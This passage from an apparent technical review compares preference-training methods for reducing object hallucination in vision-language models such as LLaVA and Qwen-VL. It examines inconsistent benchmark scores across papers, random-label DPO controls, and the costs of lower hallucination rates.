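| Yu and colleagues' method | 6,400 | – / 13.6 | – / 12.3 | – / 30 |

Yang and colleagues retested the untrained model, HA-DPO, POVID and RLAIF-V from the official checkpoints with greedy decoding. They copied HALVA's scores from its own paper, where the untrained model had different scores. As a result, their table understates HALVA's reduction in the AMBER rate (2.5 points, compared with 4.2 in HALVA's paper) and overstates its reduction on CHAIR (14 points, compared with 8.6).

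Yu and colleagues do not mark which scores they retested. Their AMBER and MMHal-Bench figures for the untrained model, HALVA, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V match the other table exactly. GPT-4 grades MMHal-Bench, and two separate gradings would rarely agree so closely, so these figures are probably copies. The Object HalBench figures, except HALVA's, differ slightly and appear to come from new tests. The second table therefore adds little independent evidence on AMBER and MMHal-Bench.

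In both tables, models trained with RLAIF-V or OPA-DPO hallucinate far less than those trained with HALVA, HA-DPO or POVID. The source of the negatives does not explain this difference. HA-DPO also builds its negatives from a model's own mistakes, yet LLaVA hallucinates about as much after training as before. RLAIF-V differs from HA-DPO in the judge, the chosen answers, the number of training rounds and the wording of the negatives.

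The ranking of the leading methods also depends on the benchmark. OPA-DPO beats RLAIF-V on AMBER but loses to it by about seven answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. On Object HalBench, the gap between them is nine descriptions out of 300 in one table and two in the other. The amount of training data can matter more than this gap. When Yang and colleagues doubled their training set from 2,400 to 4,800 examples, OPA-DPO's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 18.7% to 13.0%.

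Percentages in abstracts also need careful reading. Yang and colleagues credit OPA-DPO with a further 13.26% reduction on AMBER compared with the best earlier method. The gap in their table is 4.6 percentage points, which is 13.26% of the untrained model's rate of 34.7% but 28% of RLAIF-V's rate.

### How far one method's score can move

POVID's scores vary the most:

| Source of the scores | Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B | With POVID | Drop |
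|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, POVID's own paper (CHAIR) | 66.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Yu and colleagues (Object HalBench) | 55.0 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| Yang and colleagues (Object HalBench) | 55.7 | 50.7 | 5.0 |

All three rows give the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, quote another score for POVID, 40.4%, from RLAIF-V's paper.

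The untrained model's rate is about 11 points higher in the POVID paper than in the retests, so the prompt, the images or the length limit probably differed. Small changes like these can have large effects. For example, a slight rewording of the prompt nearly doubled LLaVA's CHAIR rate. Zhou and colleagues attribute POVID's strength in captioning to the long captions in its training data, so a test with similar prompts may favour it.

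The gap between the two retests is harder to explain this way, because both teams got nearly the same result for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 167 of its 300 descriptions, and Yu and colleagues in 165. For the POVID model, the counts were 152 and 110. Chance is unlikely to produce a difference of 42 descriptions, and different images or prompts could explain it only if they affected the POVID model much more than the untrained one. The teams may have used different checkpoints, or the same checkpoint with a different prompt template.

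Another possible explanation is that the descriptions differed in length. In the two retests, 15.3% and 15.4% of the mentioned objects were false. If each mention independently has a 15% chance of being false, a description that mentions four objects contains an error 48% of the time, and one that mentions three contains an error 39% of the time. Slightly shorter descriptions could therefore produce much of the gap even if the model were no more accurate.

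HA-DPO shows the opposite pattern. Its rates by response are nearly equal in the two retests, but the share of false mentions is 14.5% in one and 9.6% in the other. RLAIF-V's rate on Object HalBench also varies, from 8.5% in its own paper to 16.0% and 14.7% in the retests. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) notes that RLAIF-V generates 32 answers and keeps the best one, which may explain the gap because this should lower the rate without any change to the trained model.

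These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. HALVA has the same Object HalBench score in both tables, but it beats POVID by nine points in one and loses by five in the other. The much larger gap between these methods and RLAIF-V appears in every retest.

### The same losses on POVID's and RLAIF-V's data

A comparison within one paper avoids many of these problems. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID's data and on RLAIF-V's, using ordinary DPO and their own method, EMPO. EMPO adds rejected images and rejected instructions to the usual rejected responses. A rejected instruction is the original question with an object, attribute or relation changed so that the correct answer no longer fits. EMPO also gives more weight to words that name objects and their properties.

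| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, by response (lower is better) | MMHal-Bench rate (lower is better) | AMBER yes/no F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 52.7 | 77.7 |
| DPO, POVID data | 48.9 | 56.0 | 78.9 |
| DPO, RLAIF-V data | 19.1 | 36.6 | 81.5 |
| EMPO, POVID data | 38.1 | 49.1 | 87.1 |
| EMPO, RLAIF-V data | 7.2 | 25.6 | 87.7 |

Changing the dataset lowered the Object HalBench rate by about 30 points under either loss, and changing the loss lowered it by 11 or 12. For yes/no questions the loss mattered more, and with EMPO the two datasets gave almost the same score.

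Wu and colleagues present the two EMPO rows as a comparison of ways to construct rejected responses, and conclude that RLAIF-V's way is much better. But the datasets also differ in size, sources and chosen answers. POVID has 17,332 entries and RLAIF-V has 81,342 (Yang and colleagues' table lists 16,000). POVID draws its images and questions from one instruction dataset, while RLAIF-V draws them from seven sources. For the chosen answer, POVID keeps the one in the dataset, and RLAIF-V uses whichever of the model's own answers a judge prefers.

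The paper is also unclear about what the POVID-style negatives were. One passage attributes them to GPT-4V, which would make them injected. Two others describe a vision-language model's responses to altered inputs, which would make them provoked. The result is good evidence for RLAIF-V's dataset as a whole but weak evidence about its negatives.

A separate experiment in the same paper trained EMPO without rejected responses, using only rejected images and rejected instructions paired with the chosen answers from RLAIF-V's data. The Object HalBench rate still fell from 52.3% to 11.2%. Adding the rejected responses lowered it further, to 7.2%, and lowered the MMHal-Bench rate from 32.1% to 25.6%. Ordinary DPO, which uses only the rejected responses, had reached 19.1% on Object HalBench and 36.6% on MMHal-Bench. The benefits of the different kinds of negative overlap heavily, so even when a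 method has very good results, its hallucinated text may contribute little to them.

In the paper's cleanest test of how to make a negative, Wu and colleagues replaced their edited instructions with random ones from other training examples. The Object HalBench rate barely changed (7.6% against 7.2%), but the MMHal-Bench rate was 39.9% with random instructions and 25.6% with edited ones. A model can easily tell a random question from the right one without looking at the image, so the difference fits the case for hard negatives. This result may not hold for rejected responses.

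### Edited captions and a model's own errors

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, compared kinds of negatives on a newer model. They trained reward models, which score answers, rather than the model that writes them. Each reward model was a single linear layer that took the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL model as input, so the training pairs largely determined what it learned.

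One version used errors injected by rule. The chosen answer was a caption from an existing dataset, and most negatives were the same caption with a colour, number, size or position changed. The rest had shuffled sentences or the ending of another caption. A second version used mined negatives. Qwen3-VL wrote 16 answers to each prompt, an automatic checker sorted them into right and wrong, and each pair matched a right answer with a wrong one.

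They then had a model write 16 captions for each image and let the reward model choose one. These are the shares of chosen captions with a hallucinated object, on one set of 500 COCO prompts:

| How the caption was chosen | Qwen3-VL-2B wrote the captions | Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the captions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely caption | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| Reward model trained on edited captions | 37.6 | 40.0 |
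| Reward model trained on the model's own errors | 31.2 | 33.2 |
| Best available caption each time | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Only the reward model trained on mined errors improved on the most likely caption. Averaged over four such tests, it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 7.1. A version trained without pairs from one of the two prompt sets still lowered the rate on that set by 4.1 points. The reward model trained on edited captions could detect planted mistakes, ranking the edited caption below the original at least 93% of the time, but this did not help it find the most truthful of 16 real captions.

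A third kind of pair used a human-written caption as the chosen answer and Qwen3-VL's own caption for the same image as the negative, whether or not it contained an error. In all four tests, the reward model trained on these pairs picked more hallucinated captions than a random choice would have. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human writing from model writing, much as HA-DPO's early training pairs let MiniGPT-4 learn GPT-4's style.

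These experiments support mined negatives over injected ones, with some reservations. The caption labels and the evaluation scores both came from CHAIR, so the gain concerns COCO's 80 object types and may not extend to other errors. About 70% of the mined pairs came from questions rather than captions. On VL-RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the version trained on mined errors scored 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the version trained on edited captions.

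### DPO with random labels

Li and colleagues also ran DPO on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with a control that other work on hallucination usually lacks. They used the model's own answers to 500 prompts from each of four tasks, two of which were captioning, and built three sets of pairs:

- verified pairs, in which the checker had found one answer right and the other wrong
- pairs of the answers that a reward model trained on edited captions scored highest and lowest
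- random pairs, with two of the model's answers in arbitrary order

All three models were trained with the same settings ($\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of 0.000001 and two passes over the data) and then tested on 500 COCO captions.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Captions with a hallucinated object | Share of mentioned objects that are false | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
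| None | | 223 (44.6%) | 8.3% | 245 |
| Verified | 3,462 | 207 (41.4%) | 7.3% | 242 |
| Picked by the reward model | 2,000 | 195 (39.0%) | 7.9% | 228 |
| Random | 1,999 | 206 (41.2%) | 8.2% | 245 |

Random labels worked as well as verified ones on the caption-level measure. Li and colleagues call a round of DPO on self-generated pairs a "mild, label-agnostic hallucination reducer". None of the three sets significantly changed accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions.

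It is not obvious why random labels would help at all. If a coin decides which of two answers is the chosen one, the expected loss for the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is smallest at a margin of $\Delta = 0$, where training starts. Each pair still pushes the model in some direction, but the pushes are not consistent across many pairs. The drop of 17 captions may therefore be mostly chance. If the two sets of 500 captions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, and the observed difference is 3.4 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both sets use the same images.

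The share of false mentions supports this reading. It barely changed with random pairs (8.3% to 8.2%) but fell by one percentage point with verified pairs, so correct labels may have taught the model something that the caption-level rate did not capture. The reward model's pairs gave the lowest caption-level rate, but they also made the captions 7% shorter.

The control has limits. The model is small, Li and colleagues describe the update as small, and they ran a single round. The verified set is larger than the random one. Between 19% and 27% of the pairs were skipped in training because they exceeded a length limit. The test captions also appear to use the same 500 COCO prompts as some of the training pairs.

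Random labels have not produced a drop close to the one Yang and colleagues measured for RLAIF-V, from 55.7% to 16.0%, so the control does not cast doubt on results of that size. But a paper that reports a drop of three to six points after DPO cannot attribute it to carefully made negatives unless it also trains on the same pairs with shuffled labels.

### What lower hallucination rates cost

Most of the methods that hallucinate least also mention fewer real objects. On AMBER, OPA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yu and colleagues measured 45.5% for OPA-DPO. Their method scored 48.6% and RLAIF-V 50.4%. HALVA raised coverage to 53.0%, but it reduced hallucination much less.

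With OPA-DPO, the share of mentioned objects that were false fell from 7.7% to 2.2%. Leaving objects out at random would not change that share, so the model must have left out mainly the doubtful ones, and shorter lists do not explain most of the improvement. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a slightly conservative strategy, and in their example, the trained model drops true details along with false ones.

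The same caution shows up in yes/no answers. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and precision on POPE's 3,000 adversarial questions. From those figures one can work out how often each model answered "yes":

| Model | "Yes" to 1,500 questions about present objects | "Yes" to 1,500 questions about absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,194 | 146 | 84.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 1,000 | 53 | 81.6% |
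| OPA-DPO | 1,025 | 47 | 82.6% |

OPA-DPO made 99 fewer false claims but missed 169 more objects that were there, so its overall accuracy fell even though its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether a false "yes" or a missed object matters more in a given setting.

Repetition is a third drawback, and the usual hallucination measures can miss it. With the full OPA-DPO method, 0.6% of AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. Removing the rejected images from the loss raised this rate to 15.7%, while removing the term that keeps chosen answers from becoming less likely raised it to 6.7%. A description that repeats a true sentence until it reaches the length limit is useless, but AMBER counts it as free of hallucination.

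Preference training can also weaken general skills. Wu and colleagues found that DPO on RLAIF-V's data lowered LLaVA's score on the perception part of MME from 1,496.7 to 1,356.7, while its reasoning score rose slightly. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested four preference methods on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images. The original model answered 43.5% correctly, and the four trained versions answered between 27.8% and 31.6% correctly. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the test's long, complicated instructions, which a small model may follow less well after further training.

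### Results on newer models

The comparisons of HALVA, POVID, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V all use LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. No published table compares these methods on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3 under one protocol, so it is unknown whether their ranking would hold on those models.

Zou and colleagues come closest for Qwen2.5-VL, but they compare losses instead of ways of making negatives. Every method in their study trains on the same 8,000 examples, some from RLAIF-V's dataset and the rest built by its procedure. They compare ordinary DPO with mDPO, which adds a rejected image, with CHiP, and with their own method, OPPO. OPPO trains the model to find a correct answer more likely when the relevant part of the picture is enlarged, and less likely when the picture is noisy. These are the AMBER hallucination rates:

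| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| DPO | 34.5 | 38.3 | 20.5 |
| mDPO | 24.5 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| CHiP | 19.9 | 27.2 | 20.3 |
| OPPO | 14.9 | 26.4 | 19.2 |

The methods' scores span 20 points on LLaVA-1.5 but less than two on Qwen2.5-VL, where mDPO also falls behind ordinary DPO. A difference of 0.3 points amounts to three descriptions, so the order of the middle three methods on Qwen2.5-VL means little. Zou and colleagues report that they reran all the baselines in one pipeline. But seven of mDPO's scores on LLaVA-1.5 exactly match those that Yang and colleagues had copied from the mDPO paper, so the mDPO results on LLaVA-1.5 may not come from a new test.

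One explanation for the small gains is that Qwen2.5-VL makes fewer of the mistakes these methods correct. Another is that the training data suits it badly. Other open models wrote the answers in RLAIF-V's dataset, so many of their errors may be ones Qwen2.5-VL would not make. In VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues used the same edited pairs for every model, and Qwen2.5-VL gained much less than LLaVA-1.5, which fits either explanation.

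Mining fresh errors from the newer model gives mixed results. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SENTINEL cut the Object HalBench rate by more than two thirds, but P2-DPO cut the AMBER rate by only about four points. The papers also report different baseline rates for this model. Zou and colleagues give the untrained model an Object HalBench rate of 40.7%, against 15.0% in SENTINEL's paper, and an AMBER rate of 21.1%, against 29.0% in P2-DPO's. The problem with POVID's scores therefore persists in newer models.

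Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* that their method, INFUSE, lowered the AMBER hallucination rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 26.5% to 13.0% and raised coverage from 62.3% to 67.4%. INFUSE trains on 2,000 examples from RLHF-V, each with a corrected answer and a hallucinated one. It replaces DPO with losses that pull the model's internal representation of its own answer towards the corrected answer and away from hallucinated ones. Other losses make the model's representation of an image more stable when parts of the image are hidden.

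Sarker and colleagues compared INFUSE with ordinary DPO on the same data only for the older LLaVA-1.6, where DPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 48.6% to 41.4% and INFUSE lowered it to 24.3%. The Qwen3-VL result therefore shows that training can still halve a newer model's hallucination rate on this benchmark, but not which negatives work best. Their MMHal-Bench scores also need caution, because the overall score for Qwen3-VL is 3.82, while the eight category scores, which cover equal numbers of questions, average 3.64.

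The closest result for the InternVL family is TL-DPO's improvement on InternVL-2.5, an earlier version than InternVL3. That result doesn't include a comparison with any other kind of negative.
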